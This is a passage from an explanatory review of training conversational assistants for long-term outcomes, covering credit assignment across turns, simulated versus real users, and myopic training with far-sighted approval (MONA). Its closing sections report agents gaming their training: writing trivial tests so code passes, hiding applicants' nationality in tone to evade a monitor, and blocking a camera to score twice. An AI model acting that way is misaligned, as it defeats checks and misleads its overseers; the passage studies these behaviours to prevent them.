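| Existing dataset | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Current assistant | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Each change added roughly 2.5 points. The test used 500 prompts, so the win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about 2 points, and these differences are modest evidence. The pattern over time is clearer. The method in the top left won 60.0 per cent of comparisons at the first turn but only 48.4 per cent at the fifth, while REFUEL rose from 55.2 to 58.6 per cent.

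Looking further ahead did not always help. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the user's questions in advance. Training every turn on conversations from an existing dataset won only 34.4 per cent of comparisons on one set of prompts, while training the last reply alone won 70.4 per cent and REFUEL won 79.6 per cent.

### Dividing credit among the turns

Running each conversation once and dividing the credit among its turns takes less compute. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. It introduces eight tasks with simulated users, such as planning a trip or guessing what the user has in mind, and rewards each turn that makes measurable progress.

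Using those rewards unchanged made training collapse. In the guessing game, a question that narrows down the answer gets no immediate reward, so training does not reinforce it. One remedy is reward-to-go, which credits each turn with the return from that turn onwards.

At γ = 1, the two opening replies in the clarifying-question example get 7 and 5, the same as their multiturn-aware rewards, without any extra simulation. But each total comes from a single conversation, so luck later in that conversation also changes the credit for the first reply.

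The training algorithm, GRPO, ran eight conversations for each task and compared their overall scores. Qian's team computed those scores by adding up the turn rewards, with or without discounting later ones. They tried equal credit for all turns, reward-to-go, and a rescaling that gives some credit even to turns with no reward of their own.

| Credit for each turn | Conversation score | Average result, 8B model | Average result, 4B model |
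|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Rescaled | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |

Discounting the conversation score improved both models, but trying to distinguish useful turns from others did not. Discounting favours conversations that make progress early. It does not penalise a question that leads to progress, because every turn shares the credit for the whole conversation.

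Qian and colleagues attribute the disappointing results for individual turns to crude rules for assigning credit. Reward-to-go weights turns close to a reward most heavily, although the decisive question may have come much earlier. Rescaling gives the same credit to an insightful question and an irrelevant one if neither earns an immediate reward.

They also tested the best 4B and 8B models with real people in two games. In the guessing game, the 4B model scored 0.78 with people and 0.61 with GPT-4o as the user, and the 8B model scored 0.78 and 0.56. The people often volunteered hints, while GPT-4o mostly said "yes", "no" or "maybe", so the higher scores partly reflect more helpful users. The researchers did not test the other reward schemes with people, so the experiment does not show which scheme serves real users best.

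### Learning which turns mattered

A program can also learn the division of credit from final outcomes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, start with two copies of the assistant. They freeze one and train the other to predict whether conversations succeed. The implicit reward for turn k is

$$\mathcal{R}_k = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid \text{preceding text})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t} \mid \text{preceding text})}$$

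where y_{k,t} is a token in the turn, π_φ is the trained copy, π_ref is the frozen one and β is a scaling factor. Training raises the sum of these rewards for successful conversations and lowers it for failures. A turn gets a high reward if its wording has become more likely under the trained copy.

A normalised version divides the final outcome R among the turns:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}_k = R\,\frac{\exp(\mathcal{R}_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{R}_j/\eta)}$$

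The parameter η controls how unevenly the turns share the outcome. If a conversation earns 0.8 and its two turns have implicit rewards of 2 and 0, the turns receive 0.70 and 0.10 at η = 1.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters in three tasks with simulated users. The results below all use the same learning algorithm, called RLOO:

| How the turns receive credit | Maths accuracy | Document similarity | Medical diagnosis |
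|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn gets the full outcome | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| A random division | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| A language-model judge divides it | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Implicit rewards for single tokens | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Normalised implicit rewards for turns | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The normalised rewards did best in all three tasks. The random division beat several more sensible methods at maths, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little. Wang and colleagues also report a 34.4 per cent improvement in the overall maths score compared with giving every turn the full outcome. That score deducts points for length, and just over half the improvement came from shorter conversations.

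The method requires training and storing another model as large as the assistant. It avoids repeatedly sampling continuations from every turn, as other methods do, which Wang and colleagues say takes 8 to 10 times as many samples. Adding up the token rewards within a turn reduces variance. In one tutoring conversation, after 20 updates, the method correctly ranked the first reply, which resolved an ambiguity, as the most important, while the rewards for single tokens were still fluctuating.

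To check the credit assigned to each turn, three experts agreed on the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The normalised rewards matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance and 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. This is encouraging, but a reply could earn credit without helping if it tends to go to students with easy problems. Running two different replies from the same point, as REFUEL does, tests more directly whether a reply helps.

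### Forecasting from early signals

Some outcomes are too distant to simulate. A streaming service sees clicks at once, but it may have to wait a month to learn whether a user renews a subscription. It can instead fit a surrogate, a prediction of the later outcome from early signals. Using past users whose outcomes are known, it estimates

$$\hat Y(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

where S is the set of early signals and Y is the later outcome, such as renewal. It then scores a new recommendation policy by the average prediction for the signals the policy produces.

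This works if the signals capture everything about the policy that affects the outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, \text{policy}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

The relationship between signals and outcomes must also be the same for past and present users. Predicting past renewals accurately does not guarantee either condition.

Suppose half of past users clicked often. Of these, 60 per cent renewed, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, so the overall renewal rate was 50 per cent. A new policy uses misleading headlines and raises the share of frequent clickers to 80 per cent. The surrogate predicts a renewal rate of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent. If the headlines produce clicks without making anyone more satisfied, the true rate stays at 50 per cent, and if they annoy people, it falls. Including whether users finish what they click on could improve the forecast, because the policy affects that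 signal differently.

A service can also update its forecast as evidence arrives. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) does this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the result of each choice. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, explain that the long-term outcome in this setting becomes more predictable as early information comes in, so the algorithm doesn't have to wait for the final result. They also point out that the method doesn't address conflicts between short-term and long-term outcomes.

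### Nested policies

Rastogi and colleagues' method uses early signals, such as clicks, without treating them as forecasts of the final outcome. Because clicks are plentiful, the system uses them to learn a small set of reasonable recommendation policies. It then uses the scarcer long-term outcomes to choose among those policies for each type of user.

A system can create the family of policies in two ways. In policy modification, it learns one policy from clicks and then adjusts it, for example by moving suspected clickbait down the ranking. In feedback modification, it learns policies for different weightings of clicks, likes and purchases. The system can also have more than two levels. A policy trained on subscription renewals can choose the goal of a policy trained on weekly returns, which then adjusts the policy that ranks items.

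The system learns the upper-level choice from past records, in which some earlier policy made the choices. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\,r_i$$

where x_i describes the user, a_i is the setting the earlier policy chose, p_i is the probability with which it chose that setting, and r_i is the long-term result. If the earlier policy chose among four settings at random and the new one always chooses the first, results from the first setting count four times and the others count zero. Only a quarter of the records contribute to the estimate, so it is noisy. With thousands of possible rankings instead of four settings, the noise would be much worse. That is why the upper level chooses only among a few policies.

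The method can greatly reduce the number of long-term samples needed. In a constructed example, a policy had 50 parameters, 49 of which the system could learn from short-term data. The system needed about 98 per cent fewer long-term samples than if it had learned all 50 from long-term data. The reduction was 88.2 per cent when the researchers also counted the short-term data, with ten short-term samples counted as one long-term sample. In a small recommendation problem, Q-learning needed between 10 and 62 times as many long-term samples as the method. These reductions depend on short-term data being a good guide to most of the policy. If selecting policies by clicks rules out every policy that would serve users well, the upper level cannot choose a good one.

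Larger experiments used simulated long-term outcomes. One used the features and viewing histories of real users of a video service, with 7,829 users for training and 1,174 for testing. The policy that maximised clicks led to low return rates, while the nested policies kept return rates high but lost some clicks. In another experiment, a language model rated whole conversations for two kinds of user, a child and an expert. Choosing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each user produced better conversations than using one fixed balance. The researchers built a conflict between clicks and return visits into the recommendation task, so the results show that the method can handle such a conflict but do not show how often it occurs in practice.

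### How forecasts fail

The action with the highest forecast tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Suppose ten replies are equally good and their forecasts have independent errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The reply with the highest forecast is overestimated by about 1.5 points on average. Simulating three times as many continuations per reply reduces this overestimate to about 0.9 points. But more simulation does not remove a bias that the simulated users share, such as liking questions more than real people do.

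CollabLLM shows signs of such an error. Wu and colleagues tested it on short stories followed by questions, some of which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. It also failed to give a direct answer to 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. Its training probably contributed, both because the simulator was instructed to make vague requests early in a conversation, so asking was usually worthwhile, and because the interactivity judge gave its highest rating to assistants that asked all the relevant questions. Some people in the user study complained that the assistant asked them to repeat information they had already given.

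Forecasts can also depend on a particular simulator. Qian's team found that training with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally gave better results than training with the weaker Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o also simulated the user in the tests, and the researchers suspect that using the same simulator for training and testing helped the agents.

A policy can also learn to exploit the model that scores the finished conversation. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with fixed questions, a method that trained only the last reply reached a reward-model score of 0.93, while REFUEL reached 0.87. But when GPT-4 judged the conversations, REFUEL won 79.6 per cent of its comparisons and the other method won 70.4 per cent. GPT-4 may have different preferences from the reward model. One would also expect this result if the first method had learned to exploit the reward model, which a longer simulation would not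 have prevented.

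## Language models in place of users, compared with people

The accuracy of a forecast conversation depends on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one. CollabLLM used separate language models as user and judge. A model can do well in one role and badly in the other, for example by writing like a customer but giving ratings that no customer would give. Even a model that does well in both is useful for training only if people prefer the assistant trained with it.

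### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied both jobs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but here 451 people did so on 165 tasks. Each person received instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and then answered a survey about whether the task had succeeded and how the conversation had gone. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the researchers could compare people with other people. The study also had 31 language models play the same customers.

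The models mostly wrote longer, politer and more uniform messages than people did. GPT-4o is a typical example:

| Percentage of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contains a polite phrase | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switches to a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed just a name and postcode, later wrote "I am not sure" when the agent asked about the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, in the user's place, gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip.

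Cooperative simulated customers make an agent look better than it is. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

Simulated users can also distort a forecast. In the clarifying-question example, asking is worth 2 + 5 = 7 because the user's reply settles the ambiguity. Suppose real users reply unhelpfully half the time, which makes the next turn worth 1 instead of 5. Asking is then worth 2 + 3 = 5 on average, no better than answering at once. An assistant trained with simulated users who always explain themselves fully would still learn to ask.

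### An index of resemblance

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulator with the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information they contain, how the customer asks questions and expresses doubt, and how the customer reacts to problems. Each behaviour score averages several measures like those in the table above. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, it contributes

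$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's rate of polite messages, 49.0 against 15.3, scores 48 on this formula, and its rate of very short messages scores 7.

The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the gaps in success rate, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. The sixth compares the survey answers that the simulator and people give about the same conversations. With D₁ to D₄ for behaviour, ECE for the average gap in success rates and MAE for the average error in ratings, the index is

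$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\big]$$

The first column of results below shows how closely the groups of people resembled one another, which is a realistic upper limit for the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. UserLM-8B is a smaller model trained on real users' messages.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
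|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

About two-thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people comes from style and ratings. Some style measures, such as how often a customer types a dash, probably matter little for training, but whether a customer reveals everything in the first message could matter a great deal. The index gives style and information equal weight, so it measures resemblance better than it measures usefulness.

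The index also compares averages over many conversations. It would not detect a simulator that expressed frustration as often as people do but at the wrong moments, because the researchers counted reactions in all messages, not only in those that followed an error.

The people in this study were also playing a role. They lived in the United States, had no money at stake, and followed written instructions. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly, and in a test this filter rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations. Real customers may well be less orderly than these participants, which would make the true gap between language models and people larger.

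### Generous ratings and a strict reward

The simulators rated the experience of talking to the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's, overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18 per cent. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

The benchmark's reward does not use these ratings. It is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6 per cent of conversations successful when the reward was 0, and 33 per cent unsuccessful or only partly successful when it was 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities in the survey were almost the same in both groups.

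The reward differs from customers' judgments for several reasons. Because it requires an exact match, it can reject a valid solution that the benchmark's designers didn't foresee. It also counts a correct refusal as a success, even though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. Among conversations in which customers reported that a policy had prevented the agent from helping, 81 per cent received a reward of 1. Finally, a database check can't measure how much effort the customer had to make.

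Zhou and colleagues fairly conclude that the reward misses much of what users care about, but the customers' ratings are also imperfect. They rated the agent as soon as the chat ended, before any refund or ticket could arrive. A customer may report success because the agent said the refund was on its way, even if it had changed the wrong order. Participants could see some of the agent's tool calls, which gave them more evidence than most customers have, but they couldn't check it against later events. The database check is crude, and τ-bench has known errors in its tasks and rewards, but the check measures an outcome that the customer may not know about. The study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from a poor reward and how much from customers' mistaken beliefs.

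### Predicting one person's judgements

Most language-model judges are designed to match the majority, which hides differences between people. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individuals' judgements instead. They asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option, and collected 4,200 judgements. They then gave a language model one to eight of a person's earlier judgements and had it predict that person's choices on new pairs. Some versions also included the person's spoken explanations or a log of how they had used the screen.

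| Percentage of choices predicted correctly | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Judge without personal examples, average of four models | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Judge with personal examples, average of all versions | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations | 58.1 | 55.8 |

Without personal examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.2 and 50.0 on the two tasks, and the best-supported version did significantly better on both. Explanations helped most, while screen logs often made predictions worse. Examples from the person being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, which shows that the model was using some personal information.

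However, the method did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's most frequent choice. It was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness. He and colleagues also looked at the roughly one-fifth of cases in which a person disagreed with the majority. The method predicted about 36 per cent of these correctly, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess among three options and none for a judge that always matched the majority.

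People who often chose "neutral" were especially hard to predict on helpfulness. If a simulated judge picks a winner where the person had no preference, the assistant learns from a difference that the person didn't care about. Scripted evaluators have the same problem with nearly identical clips. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs again, so nobody knows how consistent the annotators were or how close 58 per cent is to the best possible result.

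### Four simulated users and one assistant

An unrealistic simulated user might still teach an assistant useful habits, so its effect on training needs to be tested separately. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and each received a summary of what the user wanted.

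The simplest simulator role-played the user throughout, including the first message, with instructions adapted from CollabLLM. Another started from a real user's first message and role-played the rest. A third did the same but with a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one. The last also started from a real message, but the researchers had fine-tuned it to predict users' next messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

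Each simulated conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two language-model judges then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The judges received the summary of the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer the goal from the messages.

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. For each request, three other language models checked the assistant's reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

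| Simulated user in training | Requirements met (%) | Wins against the original assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | – |
| Role-play from the first message | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| The same, with a random personality | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5 | 68.4 |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no clear difference in maths or coding. Using a larger model made no significant difference for role-play but helped for fine-tuning, and the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator met 64.8 per cent of the requirements.

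Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two of three assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play against original | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
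| Fine-tuned simulator against original | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator against simplest role-play | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the simplest role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people did not prefer the trained assistant to the original. With the fine-tuned user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. Testing the assistant with a simulator it had not trained with therefore revealed a problem that was not visible in its score with its own simulator.

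The study with people included only the simplest form of role-play, which was also the only simulator that invented its first message. Real first messages could explain part of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over it, since they accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the two on WildBench. So people may not notice a difference between the fine-tuned simulator and the better forms of role-play.

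The other gap is that the results give little weight to whether a reply would have helped two turns later. They mainly show which replies people liked at the time. Participants chose between single replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose, so each assistant often had to continue from its rival's reply. A clarifying question stayed in the conversation only if the participant preferred it to a full draft on that turn.

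They also do not contradict the higher satisfaction in CollabLLM's own user study, which used a larger assistant, a different reward and whole conversations with one assistant.

### Single replies or simulated conversations

A developer can avoid simulated users by taking a real conversation, stopping after one of the user's messages and rewarding only the assistant's next reply. But this training ignores later turns and never makes the assistant continue from its own earlier replies, which are the two weaknesses that REFUEL addresses.

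Suh and colleagues trained an assistant in this way with the same judges and learning algorithm. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with role-play, winning between 57.3 and 63.0 per cent of comparisons. It won 49.3 per cent against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, effectively a tie.

The researchers also tested the assistants in conversations with five simulated users. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than the single-reply assistant with all five, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The assistant trained with random personalities scored about the same as the single-reply assistant when the test user was a role-player, but 0.6 and 4.1 points lower with the two fine-tuned users.

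In these tests, looking further ahead helped only when the simulated future was realistic enough. With a poor simulator, the assistant did better when it learned from real messages and ignored what came next.

WildBench favours the single-reply assistant because it tests one reply to a real conversation, which is what single-reply training rewards. It therefore can't measure the benefit of a good question asked earlier. The simulated conversations favour the other assistants, whose training they resemble. Language models gave all the scores, and no participant in the user study talked to the single-reply assistant, so the comparison doesn't show which method people would prefer.

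In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that training in simulated conversations works better than training on fixed ones, and that making the simulator more human-like improves results further. These results are more favourable to simulation than Suh and colleagues' results with role-play, and the kind of task may explain the difference. Here the reward depends on how the assistant's final answer compares with a known correct one, so a pleasant but unhelpful conversation is less likely to score well.

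Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an unrealistic user can distort training. Let δᵢ measure how far the simulator's probabilities for the next message differ from a real user's at turn i, and let H be the number of turns. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, then

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where J is the assistant's expected return with real or simulated users. An early error has a larger weight because it can change every later turn. If δ is 0.1 at every turn and R_max is 1, the limit is 1.5 points for a conversation of five turns and 5.5 points for one of ten. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit.

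The same reasoning gives a similar upper bound for training on fixed conversations, where the error comes from the difference between the assistant's own replies and the recorded ones. Actual errors may grow much more slowly than either bound. Both bounds assume that real and simulated conversations receive the same reward for the same events. If a language model also does the scoring, its scoring mistakes add to the error.

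### Making simulated users more human

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the 6 per cent for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Emotional language became slightly rarer, despite the instruction to show frustration.

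Fine-tuning on real messages gave the best results in Suh and colleagues' experiments, but specialised simulators did poorly on τ-bench, where the four that Zhou and colleagues tested had indexes between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM-8B, which was built in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored 62.0 and sometimes opened the conversation as the service agent. Customer-service tasks require the simulated user to follow detailed instructions, and open-ended chats provide little practice at this. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle with such tasks for the same reason. Because a simulator can be human-like in one setting but not in another, a developer needs records from the setting in which the simulator will be used.

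Even the right records become less useful during training, because the assistant changes and starts producing conversations unlike any in the records. The simulator then has to predict people's responses without comparable examples. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. This limits the simulator's errors but also how far ahead the assistant can learn to plan, so a clarifying question whose benefit comes late might again go unrewarded.

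Fine-tuning has another weakness, which is that it rewards the simulator for predicting one particular message although the same person could have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward it for being hard to tell apart from the person. A language-model judge reads the person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, of which only one is real. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is

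$$r = \frac{\min(s,5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, meaning that the judge can't tell, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because a simulator that seems much more human than people do has probably learned to exploit the judge.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from similar pairs. The table shows how often people picked the simulator's message instead:

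| Training | Chats with assistants (%) | Reddit discussions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for similar content | 50 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing reward | 57 | 50 |

In chats, the Turing reward did significantly better than both alternatives. On Reddit, it clearly beat fine-tuning alone but did not clearly beat the reward for similar content. The 57 per cent is slightly too high, because a perfect imitation would fool people half the time. The simulator may have learned to exaggerate what people expect a human message to look like, which the cap was meant to prevent.

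These participants judged single messages, so a simulator could pass every test and still abandon its goal or change its mind implausibly over a whole conversation. The researchers leave for future work whether such simulators help train better assistants. Fine-tuning on real messages is the only one of these remedies with evidence that people prefer the resulting assistant, which comes from the user study by Suh and colleagues.

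### Consequences that arrive later

A simulated user could write and rate like a person during a conversation and still differ from one in how well it anticipates what happens afterwards. Zhou and colleagues, He and colleagues, Suh and colleagues and the Turing-reward study did not test whether simulated evaluators misjudge delayed consequences as people do. They collected all their human judgements before anyone had acted on the assistant's help. The judge in *RLHS* agreed with most people about which shop had served a customer better, but that result comes from only ten scenarios.

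Agreement on immediate ratings can't answer the question. Take two assistants, one honest and one misleading, with invented ratings from 1 to 5 before and after the outcome:

| Evaluator | Honest: before, after | Misleading: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Generous simulator | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| Sceptical simulator | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |

Before the outcome, both simulators' ratings are off by 0.5 points on average, so a measure like the ratings part of the User-Sim Index would score them equally. But the generous simulator is short-sighted in the same way as people, and its immediate ratings don't distinguish the two assistants. Its extra half point makes no difference to training because both assistants receive it. The sceptical simulator rates the honest assistant higher from the start, so a developer who used it would wrongly conclude that real users' immediate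 ratings are safe to train on.

An experiment with simulated evaluators would understate the harm that immediate ratings do if the simulators knew more than real users, and exaggerate it if they were too trusting. Simulated evaluators often have information that a person would get only later, if at all. In Wang, Yuan and colleagues' method, the simulated user has the correct answer throughout the conversation, so it can recognize a wrong answer immediately. In Suh and colleagues' training, the judges receive a summary of the user's goal. But Wang, Yuan and colleagues also found that prompted simulators often accept wrong answers without question, which would make them easier to mislead than many people.

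## Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted learner

Simulated conversations and hindsight ratings bring later outcomes into the reward, but they can also reward tricks that only make an outcome look good. In the clarifying-question example, suppose the assistant's hasty answer is so charming that the user will rate the next turn a 9 whatever it contains. For a learner with γ = 1, answering is then worth 4 + 9 = 13, compared with 7 for asking. An evaluator who judges the first reply alone, and foresees that the guess will probably be wrong, scores it 4 + 1 = 5, so a learner with γ = 0 that receives only this evaluator's scores will ask.

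Researchers call such tricks reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The case for keeping the learner short-sighted on purpose has three premises:

1. A learner rewarded for later outcomes can find plans of several steps that earn a high reward even though the evaluator would not endorse them.
2. A learner rewarded only with approval for its current step gains nothing in training by preparing such a plan.
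3. An evaluator can judge a step by its likely consequences well enough to train a useful agent.

If all three hold, developers can leave the foresight to the evaluator and still get an agent that works towards distant goals.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 study of clip comparisons, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after careful thought, then takes the one with the highest estimate. TAMER had already chosen actions using predicted human feedback, but Christiano's motive was safety. He expected careless ratings to produce only a careless agent, whereas a slightly wrong goal could produce one that worked against its owner and hid the problem.

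MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns this idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s_t picks the action a_t that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

With MONA it maximises

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the evaluator's far-sighted approval, which takes the place of the sum over later steps.

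Farquhar and colleagues prove that, whereas an agent in ordinary training can raise its score by influencing any later state or reward, an agent under MONA can raise the score for its current action only through the current state, reward and approval. MONA therefore doesn't reinforce a step for making a later hack possible. The agent can still gain by misleading the evaluator about its current step, so MONA doesn't protect against single-step hacks, such as flattering a user in one reply.

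### Writing one's own exam

Farquhar's team tested MONA in three tasks designed to encourage multi-step hacks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another language model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The test-writing score counted a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passed.

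Suppose the checker gives full marks, worth 0.1, to both a thorough set of tests and a trivial one, and the program passes seven of the ten thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary training gives the thorough tests a reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial tests 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Each character of code reduced the reward by 0.002 points, so leaving out the sorting command raised it by 0.016. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods received the same scores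 for each step, and the pattern held across ten runs of each.

The researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems to show much improvement. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to cheating, while MONA prevented cheating but taught the model nothing new.

### Hiding nationality in a summary

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The data was deliberately unfair, so the correct label was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one, while income and expenses predicted the label only 70 per cent of the time. The reward was +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3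 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored above that limit with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For two applications identical except for nationality, it described the English woman's finances more negatively than the Welsh woman's. When the researchers swapped the nationalities but left the labels unchanged, its reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

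The monitor contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. MONA's good result may also come partly from the model's earlier tendencies, since the approval gave almost no guidance on how to write a fair summary.

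### Blocking the camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by first blocking the camera with one of them. The second point outweighed the penalty for the extra steps, since even a full episode of 50 steps lost the agent only 0.5.

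*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* summarises released records of tests with a neural network as the agent. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 per cent and 99.9 per cent. MONA also stopped an agent from cheating when it had started out cheating every time, so it does more than keep a new agent from discovering how to cheat.

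The researchers then varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. The agent cheated more often at longer horizons. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent behaved as intended less often at short horizons, though at least one horizon still gave good results without cheating. The agent could safely plan further ahead if it needed several boxes to block the camera. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how long the shortest harmful plan was.

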